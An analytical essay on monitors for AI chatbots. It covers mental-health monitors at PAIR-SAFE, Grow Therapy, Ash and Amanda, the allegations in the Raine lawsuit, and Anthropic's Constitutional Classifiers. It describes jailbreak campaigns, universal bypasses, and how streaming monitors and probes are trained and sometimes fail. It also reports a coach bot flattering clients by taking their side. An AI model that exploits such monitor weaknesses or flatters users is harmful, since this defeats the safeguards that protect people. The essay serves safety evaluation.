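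The bigger difficulty is that the Judge both triggered the revisions and measured the improvement. When a draft has too few MI-adherent statements, the feedback prompts the main agent to affirm the client's strengths and use phrases such as "together" and "at your pace". The Judge then counts those statements in the finished conversation, so the table largely shows that the main agents can follow feedback.

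A human coder might well give less credit for the same phrases. Moyers and colleagues tell coders not to record an MI-adherent statement when in doubt, and typically to stop counting affirmations after the first two or three. With GPT-6-Sol, the Judge's supervision raised affirmations from 0.08 to 0.18 per turn, or from fewer than two to almost four in a conversation with 20 replies. During the conversation the Judge reads only four turns at a time, so it can't detect affirmations the user heard earlier.

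Human coders could have scored the finished conversations instead. *GPTCoach* (2024), which describes a chatbot for exercise coaching, reports hiring trained coders to apply the scale to the chatbot's transcripts. Starting with a weaker chatbot would also help, because current models leave little room for improvement on this scale. GPT-6-Sol's partnership score was already 4.55 out of 5 without supervision and rose to 4.97 with it. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that all ten models it tested reached a fair to good level without a monitor.

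The simulated users are another limit because their instructions hold them to a fixed profile and short answers. Their replies resembled those of the client they were imitating much more than those of other clients, so they do stay in character. But a real user might get tired of hearing "together" in every reply, or stop writing. The scale would not detect this either, since it rates only the counsellor. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from CASAA, the research centre that publishes the scale, notes that the scale leaves out the client's change talk.

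### What human raters thought

Kim and colleagues also collected human ratings, which are better evidence because they don't depend on the Judge. They recruited 60 mental health professionals online, who gave 420 ratings of single replies without knowing which ones the main agent had revised. On five-point scales, revised replies scored higher for safety (4.43 against 4.03), empathy (4.37 against 4.09) and actionability (3.43 against 2.92), as well as for readability, connection and factual consistency. Only the ratings for medical advice did not differ significantly. *PAIR-SAFE* doesn't say which main agent wrote these replies.

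A clinician on the research team then compared 48 randomly chosen drafts with their revisions. The revision was better in 30 pairs, not substantially different in 8 and worse in 10. With only one rater and 48 pairs, the true share of revisions that make a draft worse could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 34%. At the 32.67% revision rate, the Judge would send back 327 of every 1,000 replies. If the sample's proportions held, revision would improve about 204 of them, leave 54 much the same and make 68 worse.

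These 68 cases are harder to notice than a wrongly blocked reply, because the user gets a fluent, friendly answer and can't tell that the first draft was better.

### The missing questions

The clinician's main complaint was that some revisions had replaced an open question with a supportive statement. In one example, a user felt motivated to track their blood glucose. The draft praised this and asked what changes they were considering. The revision kept the praise but replaced the question with an offer to explore the options together at the user's pace, which gave the user little to respond to. The draft's question had invited the user to describe a change in their own words, which is what motivational interviewing is meant to achieve.

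This follows directly from the feedback. When the reflection-to-question ratio is too low, the main agent receives an instruction to replace at least one question with a statement. Several other kinds of feedback forbid new questions, and one of the empathy examples replaces a question with a sympathetic remark. The scale doesn't separate open questions from closed ones, so "How many drinks did you have?" and "What would you like to change?" count the same.

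With GPT-6-Sol, questions fell by half, from 0.470 to 0.235 per turn, while reflections rose by half, from 0.520 to 0.782. The drop in questions therefore raised the ratio of reflections to questions more than the extra reflections did. The average ratio per conversation rose from 1.19 to 5.62, far above the 2 that Moyers and colleagues suggest for good practice. One kind of feedback prompts the main agent to add an open question when reflections dominate too much, but questions still fell overall.

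The human sessions give little reason to cut questions. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues found that good and bad counsellors asked a similar number of questions per turn, but good ones made more reflections. Dividing the Judge's counts by the average number of counsellor turns gives 0.44 questions per turn in good sessions and 0.46 in bad ones. GPT-6-Sol was already close to those rates before the Judge intervened. Feedback to add another reflection and keep the question would have fitted this evidence better.

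None of the seven scales the 60 professionals used measures whether a reply gets the user to talk, which may be why their ratings did not show the problem. A monitor that compared each revision with its draft could catch some of these losses and send the draft instead. The Judge would be a poor choice for this because it scores a reply with fewer questions as an improvement.

### More rounds of revision

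Kim and colleagues also tested whether further rounds would help. For this test they lowered the passing threshold to two standard deviations below the average of the good human sessions, and gave another round only to conversations that still failed. The main agent was presumably GPT-5-nano, because the results match those reported for it elsewhere in *PAIR-SAFE*.

| Rounds of revision | Conversations that pass |
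|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% |
| 1 | 77.3% |
| 2 | 83.9% |
| 3 | 86.7% |
| 4 | 87.8% |

Kim and colleagues recommend stopping after one round, which they credit with most of the gain. The first round accounts for 8.2 of the 18.8 points gained in pass rate, less than half, and the second adds almost as much. But the pass rate overstates the benefit of later rounds, because conversations that have passed keep their pass and the others get another try. The rate could rise even if each round only changed the wording at random. Average scores did not improve significantly after the first round, and Kim and colleagues noticed that later revisions mostly added generic phrases. Their advice is probably right, though the pass rates alone don't support it.

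### Short extracts and missing topics

Moyers and colleagues recommend rating 20 minutes of conversation and urge caution with shorter samples. A counsellor who asks two questions in a row may be doing excellent work if the next five minutes contain many reflections, but a monitor has to produce its verdict before then.

As a check, Kim and colleagues had the Judge score single replies from CounselBench, a set of answers to mental health questions. Good answers got higher overall ratings than bad ones, but the reflection-to-question ratio did not distinguish them. The measure that leads the main agent to remove questions therefore had no demonstrated value on single replies. Even the good answers averaged only 2.72 for partnership and 2.17 for cultivating change talk, below the session-based midpoints of 2.90 and 2.52. CounselBench answers aren't motivational interviewing, and four turns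 contain more context than one reply, but thresholds from whole sessions will probably still flag some short extracts just because they are short. Thresholds from four-turn extracts of the same 259 sessions would avoid this.

People don't always apply the overall ratings consistently either. In *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, a trial that used an earlier version of the scale, raters agreed so poorly on these ratings that the researchers dropped them and kept only the counts.

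The rubric also covers only part of what can go wrong in a conversation about mental health. The Judge is prompted to ignore medical and therapeutic accuracy, so a warm, collaborative reply with a false claim about alcohol withdrawal could pass. Moyers and colleagues think the scale is of limited use when there is no particular behaviour to change, which would exclude many people who write to a chatbot because they are lonely or grieving. Kim and colleagues warn that the system is not meant for crises or self-harm, and that a high score doesn't show that a chatbot can respond safely to someone who is suicidal.

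## Monitoring for suicide risk at Grow Therapy and in ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues could leave crises outside the scope of their system, but a company whose chatbot talks to distressed people will encounter crises. A monitor for suicide risk mostly assesses the user rather than the main agent, and its score is an estimate of whether the user is in danger.

Deciding what to do after a high score is harder than assigning the score. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, pauses the conversation and alerts the patient's therapist. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages to ChatGPT but never stopped a conversation.

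### A coach with a therapist behind it

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that Grow Therapy's clients use between appointments. It held 352,649 conversations over ten months. The main agent, which the company calls a coach, has instructions that allow it to practise skills from therapy with the client, but not to diagnose, recommend medicines or handle a crisis.

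When a client writes a message, the software sends it to two language models at the same time. One writes the coach's reply. The other is the monitor, which looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. It judges the message in context and doesn't search for fixed words. The client receives the coach's reply if the monitor finds no problem. Otherwise the response depends on the level of concern:

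| Level of concern | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Conflict in a relationship | The system asks whether the client feels safe at home and encourages contact with people who can help |
| Lower | Difficulty with alcohol or drugs | The system offers information and suggests talking to the therapist |
| Higher | Active suicidal thoughts, self-harm or signs of danger | The conversation pauses, crisis resources such as the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline appear, and the therapist receives an alert |

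After the coach is paused for a client, the therapist decides whether the client can use it again. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off for one client or all of them. A high score therefore reaches someone who knows the client and is already responsible for their care, which isn't possible with most chatbots.

The therapist may be asleep or with another patient when the alert arrives. Scult and colleagues don't report how many alerts the system sent or how quickly therapists responded. Scult and colleagues acknowledge that a client who is locked out could open a general-purpose chatbot instead, but say that in their experience clients see the benefit of a supervised tool.

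They argue against having a clinician approve every reply, because people who watch for rare events struggle to stay attentive for more than about 30 minutes. This is a better argument than cost. Reading all the conversations afterwards, at five minutes each, would take about 29,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working full time for the ten months, which is expensive but possible for a company. Approving each reply before the client sees it would be much harder, since clients write at all hours and expect an answer.

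### Panic and the threshold

Clinicians at Grow Therapy review a selection of conversations after they end. They noticed that the monitor was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need. Someone having a panic attack may write that they can't breathe or feel they are about to die, which is easy to mistake for a crisis. The team recalibrated the thresholds for such cases. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced needless interruptions without weakening detection of real danger.

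A false alarm at the higher level does more harm here than a blocked reply does in an ordinary chatbot. The client loses the conversation in the middle of an attack and can't resume it until the therapist restores access. The therapist gets a needless alert and may take the next one less seriously. If 1% of Grow Therapy's conversations had ended this way, there would have been about 3,500 interruptions in ten months, or 12 a day.

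The claim that detection did not get worse is harder to assess, because Scult and colleagues give no figures for it. Raising a threshold normally causes more missed cases, as it did in Apple's experiments with safety classifiers. A narrower change, such as an instruction to distinguish fear of dying from a wish to die, might avoid this, but Scult and colleagues don't describe the change in that much detail.

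A good test would take conversations that clinicians have confirmed as crises, score each one with the old and new settings, and count those that only the old settings caught. If there were none among 300 crises, the true rate of such misses would probably be below 1%. This estimate uses the rule of three, a rule of thumb that when something never happens in n cases, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/n.

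### A bad reply to a client who is safe

The clinicians also found that the coach took clients' side in conflicts. It accepted and reinforced their descriptions of other people instead of helping them think about their own part, as a coach should.

Scult and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mock conversation. A client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder who snaps at people and blames it on mood swings. The coach calls the friendship unhealthy, suggests keeping away from the friend and praises the client for being patient. It never asks what else might be going on. An automated evaluator rated the conversation unacceptable on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), effectiveness and staying within the coach's role.

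Nothing the client wrote in that conversation signals danger, so even a live monitor that caught every suicidal client would not intervene. The monitor also can't read the coach's next reply, because it runs while the coach is still writing. g-AMIE's guardrail agent does read each draft, but that kind of check might also miss side-taking, because one supportive sentence about a difficult friend is harmless and the problem only becomes clear after several.

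A separate model scores every conversation after it ends and flags those with low scores, which the clinicians review more often. They confirmed problems in flagged conversations at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues conclude that the flags capture a substantial proportion of the quality problems, but whether they do depends on how many conversations the model flags. At a fourfold rate, flagging 5% of conversations would catch only 17% of those with problems, while flagging 20% would catch half.

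The team traced the side-taking to the coach's memory. As the client's version of events built up over many turns, the coach increasingly mirrored the client's feelings. When the team gave the coach less of the earlier conversation, its sycophancy scores improved, though Scult and colleagues don't say by how much. The team made this fix in the main agent, and the live monitor played no part in finding or fixing the fault.

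Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They report neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate for the live monitor. Their account shows how such a system works and what kinds of error clinicians find in it, but it is weak evidence that the monitor catches most clients in danger.

### Counting misses in 20,000 conversations

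Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tried to count the cases that a similar system missed. They studied Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Its developers trained the main agent to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to give out crisis contacts itself. A separate monitor reads the user's messages but can't see the main agent's replies.

The monitor is a cascade in which a slower language model confirms or rejects flags from a lightweight classifier. If the language model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the main agent's replies more closely for up to five turns. The conversation continues, so a false alarm disrupts the user much less than at Grow Therapy, where it pauses the conversation.

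For the audit, Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. Another language model, the judge, assessed each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists read the conversations that the judge flagged but the monitor had not.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
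| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of those, the monitor had caught | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists reviewed the rest | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Main agent had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

The monitor missed 80 conversations with a confirmed risk. The main agent still gave crisis resources in 77 of them, but not in the other three, which concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is three out of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800, so there was nothing to respond to. The main agent failed in 3.75% of the 80 conversations where it was the only safeguard left.

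The same numbers give a rough estimate of the share of real risks the monitor caught. Psychologists didn't check the 456 conversations it had flagged. If all of them contained a real risk, the monitor caught 456 of 536, or 85%. If only half did, it caught 228 of 308, or 74%. Conversations that the judge overlooked could raise or lower these figures. Still, the monitor alone would probably have left many users without crisis contacts.

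One of the monitor's misses involved a user's private code. The user had told Ash that shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how strong the urge was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the monitor did not react because the messages did not mention harm explicitly. The main agent remembered the earlier message, recognised the code and gave crisis resources. Memory helped in this case, whereas a long memory made the replies of Grow Therapy's coach worse.

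Stamatis and colleagues also had psychologists read 600 random conversations without knowing what the judge or the monitor had decided. Six contained a risk, and the main agent had responded to all six. By the rule of three, at most about 0.5% of all conversations contain a risk that gets no response. But risky conversations are rare, as in the base-rate example. They made up only 1% of the sample, so a limit of 0.5% would still allow the system to fail half of the users who needed it, and six successes out of six are too few to rule that out.

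The sample covers only users who agreed to share their data for research, and they may differ from those who declined. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company has funded a fifth author's research. The study still provides much better evidence than Grow Therapy does, because readers can see the counts and calculate other rates from them.

Staffing can also determine a threshold. In the audit, Stamatis and colleagues made the judge's threshold stricter in December because the September setting gave the psychologists more conversations than they could keep up with. The September results gave some support for the stricter threshold, since none of the 318 conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two runs contained a risk that had received no response.

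### Amanda and its supervisor

Ash's main agent and monitor differ in their training and in what they read, but those in Amanda, a chatbot for relationship and mental health problems, run on the same model. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026), Vowels, Vohra and colleagues built a version of Amanda with three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Amanda talks to the user while a supervisor watches for suicide risk, partner violence and substance misuse. If the supervisor detects one of these, a risk assessor takes over and asks a fixed list of questions. If the answers show a clear risk, the software displays contact details and ends the conversation. Otherwise it returns the user to Amanda.

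In an earlier study, Amanda alone detected risk in fewer than half of the cases where a human coder did. To test the new version safely, research assistants role-played 40 cases based on real people's experiences. The assessor asked every required question in the suicide and self-harm cases, 95% of them in the partner violence cases and 87% in the substance misuse cases. Some omissions were due to poor judgement. For example, when a user said they no longer took drugs, the assessor sometimes skipped the questions about frequency without finding out how recently they had stopped.

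These results suggest that the supervisor usually detected the risk, because the assessor starts only when it does. But Vowels and colleagues don't report the supervisor's miss rate, and every case involved some risk, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. They also didn't try a supervisor from another model family. A prompt devoted to finding risk may be enough to make GPT-4o detect what it misses while being supportive. It may also miss the same indirect hints in both roles, and 40 scripted cases aren't enough to tell which is more common.

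### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed later by their lawyers at Edelson PC, describes the company's monitoring in some detail, though its claims represent only the parents' side.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for the probability that it contained self-harm content. They say it flagged 377 messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory also contained Adam's age. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation.

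If these figures are right, the failure was mostly that no software acted on the scores. An automatic intervention set to trigger at a score of 90% would have had 23 opportunities, and one set at 50% would have had 181. Almost any of the interventions in the pharmacy example could have been used.

The scoring allegedly failed too. On the last day, Adam uploaded a photograph that, according to his parents, showed an immediate danger to his life but scored 0% for self-harm. A monitor that scores each upload separately can't take into account the months of flagged messages before it. A rule that counted flags over several weeks could have responded to the rise long before that day. The Raines allege that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for such patterns.

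They also cite OpenAI's documentation for the claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure doesn't show how many people would score above 90% without being in danger, as a novelist or someone describing a crisis they survived years ago might. Without that number, it is hard to judge which threshold OpenAI could have enforced for all its users. The allegations concern this tool, not Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's monitor that reads its policy at runtime.

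The Raines cite ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books as evidence that OpenAI could have intervened. The comparison is imperfect because such refusals may come from the main agent's training rather than a monitor, and because cutting off a suicidal person might put them at risk, which isn't a concern when refusing to reproduce a book.

The dispute also covers the rules for the main agent. The Raines allege that until May 2024 ChatGPT had to refuse conversations about self-harm. OpenAI then allegedly told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, according to the Raines, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead asked the model to take extra care.

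The Raines believe these changes put engagement before safety. Staying in the conversation is defensible, because a person in crisis who gets a refusal may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. But if the main agent's policy was never to quit, a monitor that ended conversations would have conflicted with it, and OpenAI would have had to decide which rule came first.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

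OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing in November 2025, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

Both sides' numbers could be correct. A reply can include a crisis line and still contain something harmful, and a crisis line in the main agent's reply doesn't show that any monitor acted on a score. The Ash audit has the same problem. It counts a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources, so many of Adam's conversations might have passed.

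At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered that about a dozen cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' case, be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

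A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that design choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are product defects. The account of the flags is still an allegation.

### Changes to ChatGPT for users in distress

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

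The Raines connect this to test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, the model it released that month. By their reading, GPT-4o, which Adam used, correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests and 73.5% in tests with several turns. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference.

A separate monitor should help with this problem. It can read the latest messages without the weeks of friendly conversation that came before, so it is less likely to drift along with the main agent. But it needs enough of the history to understand those messages, as the case of the user with the private code showed.

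OpenAI also admitted that its classifier sometimes underestimates how severe a message is, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. The company said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) adds that OpenAI credited GPT-5 with significant progress in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance. That change to the main agent may lead to fewer harmful replies, but it doesn't determine what happens when a monitor flags a user.

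In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents and teenagers link their accounts. If the system detects signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's conversations, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent. This resembles Grow Therapy's alert to the therapist, but it doesn't cover adults or teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account. The Raines' demands go further. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they include mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm.

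One of the newer lawsuits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, well after these changes. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If so, a user in serious danger could still keep talking to ChatGPT without anyone being told.

Ending the conversation is easier to defend at Grow Therapy, where a therapist is notified and can follow up. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot often doesn't know who the user is or whom to call, and ending conversations would also cut off many people who were never in danger. Some interventions don't require anyone to follow up. The software could show a crisis banner, as Ash does, and block any reply that contains information about suicide methods while letting the conversation continue. A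 false alarm would then mean only one blocked reply and an unnecessary banner, so the operator could set the threshold much lower than for ending the conversation.

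## Anthropic's monitors trained from written rules

Grow Therapy's monitor looks for clients in danger, who mostly have no reason to hide it. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, also has to detect people who hide that they want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such requests are very rare, and someone who makes one may reword it hundreds of times to get past the monitor. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) described a pair of monitors for this job. Anthropic published a redesign a year later.

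Both versions are trained monitors, unlike g-AMIE's guardrail agent and PAIR-SAFE's Judge. Sharma and colleagues first tried prompted monitors. Training let them fix specific weaknesses by adding examples and use a smaller, cheaper model specialised for the task.

### From rules to examples

Training a monitor requires many examples of violations, and ordinary conversations contain very few. Anthropic generates them from the policy, which it calls a constitution. The constitution lists categories of forbidden and allowed content in everyday language. Forbidden content includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, while allowed content includes the chemistry of baking, high-school laboratory work and common medicines.

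The training data comes from these lists in five steps:

1. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes questions for the categories on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding disguises that people have used against chatbots.
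4. A model invents new attempts to get around safeguards, and the team adds those too.
5. The team mixes in harmless questions from contractors.

Without the allowed list, a monitor could do well in training by flagging everything about chemistry. The list also includes misconduct unrelated to chemical weapons, such as making a fake ID. The main agent should refuse to help with that, but this monitor's policy doesn't cover it, so flagging it would be a false alarm.

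When the policy changes, the team can edit the lists and generate new data, which is much faster than collecting and labelling conversations. But the examples are only as varied as what the models write. Claude helps write them, and the monitors that guard Claude also start out as Claude models. If Claude never writes a certain kind of violation, the monitor may never learn to detect it.

### Stopping a reply partway through

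The 2025 system uses two monitors. The first reads the user's message before the main agent answers. The second reads only the reply, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If this probability passes the threshold, the software stops the reply.

The training labels apply to whole replies, so they don't mark the token where a reply becomes harmful. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the second monitor to predict the final label from every possible opening of the reply. For a reply with T tokens, training minimises this loss:

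L = λ·L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

The label y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the score after t tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty for wrong predictions. It equals −ln p_t for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. The penalty for a score of 99% is 0.01 if the reply is harmful and 4.6 if it is harmless. L_next is the standard loss for predicting the next token. Including it with weight λ helps keep the monitor from fitting its training examples too closely.

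In live use, a single high score ends the reply, and later low scores can't undo that. To bring this into training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace each token's own score, s_t, with the highest score so far:

p_t = (1 − ω)·s_t + ω·max(s_1, …, s_t)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because it corrects only the highest-scoring token.

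A monitor can recognise a harmful reply and still stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues checked this with 10,000 automated attempts to get information about chemical weapons. The system blocked 96.7% of them. For the replies that the second monitor had stopped, they had a language model judge the text that the user would have received before the stream ended. In 117 cases, that text already contained harmful information.

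That is 1.17% of all attempts. The share is larger among replies stopped mid-stream, because the first monitor had blocked some attempts before the main agent wrote anything. If it had blocked 8,000, for example, 7% of the remaining stops would have come too late.

The software around a monitor can also fail. During adversarial testing, the monitor correctly flagged the chatbot's replies to one participant, but the software went on sending up to 128 more tokens, so the participant seemed to have beaten the system completely.

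### Results of the first version

Anthropic first invited people to try to break a strict prototype. Of the 405 people invited, 183 actively took part, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

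The next version used smaller models, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. It blocked over 95% of automated attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

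The monitors added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. Most of the text they had to process was the user's input, which Claude had already processed once. In the sample used to estimate this cost, Claude received an average of 19,323 tokens and wrote 607, so input made up 97% of the text.

People were more inventive than the automated attempts, which combined known techniques. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. The system held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal bypass. Participants had an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, to tell them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the monitors unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have responded to the attacks.

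### Reading the message and reply together

Some harmful replies look harmless without the message they answer. The 2025 system could miss these because its second monitor saw only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both monitors with one that reads the whole exchange. This monitor checks the user's message first, then scores the reply in small batches of tokens as the chatbot writes it.

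To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against a rebuilt version of the 2025 system, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the new monitor.

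The new rate is less than half the old one, but it is based on only two cases. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so the improvement could be luck. The new monitor also cost 50% more to run, because it used a larger model to read the replies.

### What a cascade saves

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, as in Ash, with a cheaper monitor in front of the expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

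cost = a + e·b

where a is the price of the first stage, b the price of the second, and e the share of traffic that reaches the second. In their cascade, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. With b set to 1, the cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The total of 0.433 is 57% less than running the second-stage monitor on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that total, or 77%.

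The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so a false alarm in the first stage just leads to a second check, but a missed attack is not checked again. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

Overall, the cost fell by a factor of 5.4, mainly because newer models and software had already cut the second stage's cost to a third. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, which is less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts. Rounding in the published figures may explain some of the difference.

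The formula also shows where to look for further savings. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the cost could not fall below 0.333. Making the second stage cheaper would therefore help little, and the next improvement had to come from the first. (OpenAI also uses two stages for biological risks, but its first stage looks for the topic, while Anthropic's looks for attempts to get around the safeguards.)

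### A probe as the first stage

A probe costs almost nothing because it reuses the main agent's activations. At every token, it multiplies each activation, from every layer, by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant (unrelated to the price b above). The result z_t, called a logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

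σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes 50%, −4 becomes 2%, and 4 becomes 98%.

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 models to show how little computation a probe takes. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

**Averaging.** A single harmless token can have an unusually high score, so the probe uses the average of the last 16 logits:

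z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 12. The 12 alone would give a probability above 99.99%, but the average score is −3, which gives about 5%.

Averaging also delays detection. With a 16-token window, if the logits jump from −4 to 4 and stay there, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero. Cunningham and colleagues tried shorter and longer windows, but about 16 tokens worked best. The live system uses a running average that blends each new logit with the previous average, so it only has to store one number.

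The probe has the same labelling problem as the 2025 monitor. If two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to forbidden content, that paragraph is labelled harmful in one training example and harmless in the other. Ordinary cross-entropy would push the probe's score for the paragraph towards 50%, which is far too high for harmless text.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe finds most suspicious:

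w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ), with the sum over all scored positions s

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

The weights add up to 1. The constant τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how much of the weight goes to the highest scores.

Take a short reply with four scored positions, where the averaged logits are −4, −4, −4 and 4. The last position gets 99.9% of the weight. The loss then depends on the true label as follows:

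| True label of the reply | Loss with equal weights | Loss with suspicion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.02 | 4.01 |

If the reply is harmful, the probe has worked as a streaming monitor should, giving low scores during the opening and a high score when the content changed. Equal weights would still penalise it heavily for the low scores. If the reply is harmless, the one high score would have cut it off, and the weighted loss penalises that mistake heavily.

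The probe is still penalized if it gives low scores throughout a harmful reply. If every position scores −4, for example, the positions get equal weight and the loss is 4.02.

In tests, averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. The combination did better than the 2025 method of training on the highest score so far.

### Combining the two scores

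In the final system, a probe reads the activations of the main agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, during every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a separate monitor trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Suppose the probe's logit is 3, a probability of 95%. If the separate monitor leans slightly towards harmless, with a logit of −1, the combined logit is 1.2, or 77%. If it leans strongly towards harmless, with a logit of −5, the combined logit is −0.6, or 35%. The second stage can therefore overrule the probe, but only if its own logit is far from zero.

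Combining scores helps most when the monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues examined this on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get forbidden information. They used an earlier probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and two separate monitors of different sizes. For each pair, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two monitors order the exchanges from least to most suspicious.

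The scores of the probe and the Haiku-based monitor were less correlated than those of the two separate monitors. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based monitor stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. The two separate monitors cost more to run together, but combining them brought only a modest gain.

Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe's errors are more independent. The correlation alone doesn't establish that, because it compares all scores, not just the wrong ones. A probe that gave random scores would have an even lower correlation. The better result from combining them is stronger evidence. The team chose the weights that worked best on the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well, so this probably made little difference.

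The reason the probe's scores differ is less clear. The probe reads activations from a larger model than either separate monitor was built on, so the benefit could come from the larger model, from reading activations, or both. A separate monitor trained from Sonnet 4 would help distinguish these explanations. The team had such a monitor and used it to label the probe's training data, but didn't include it in the comparison.

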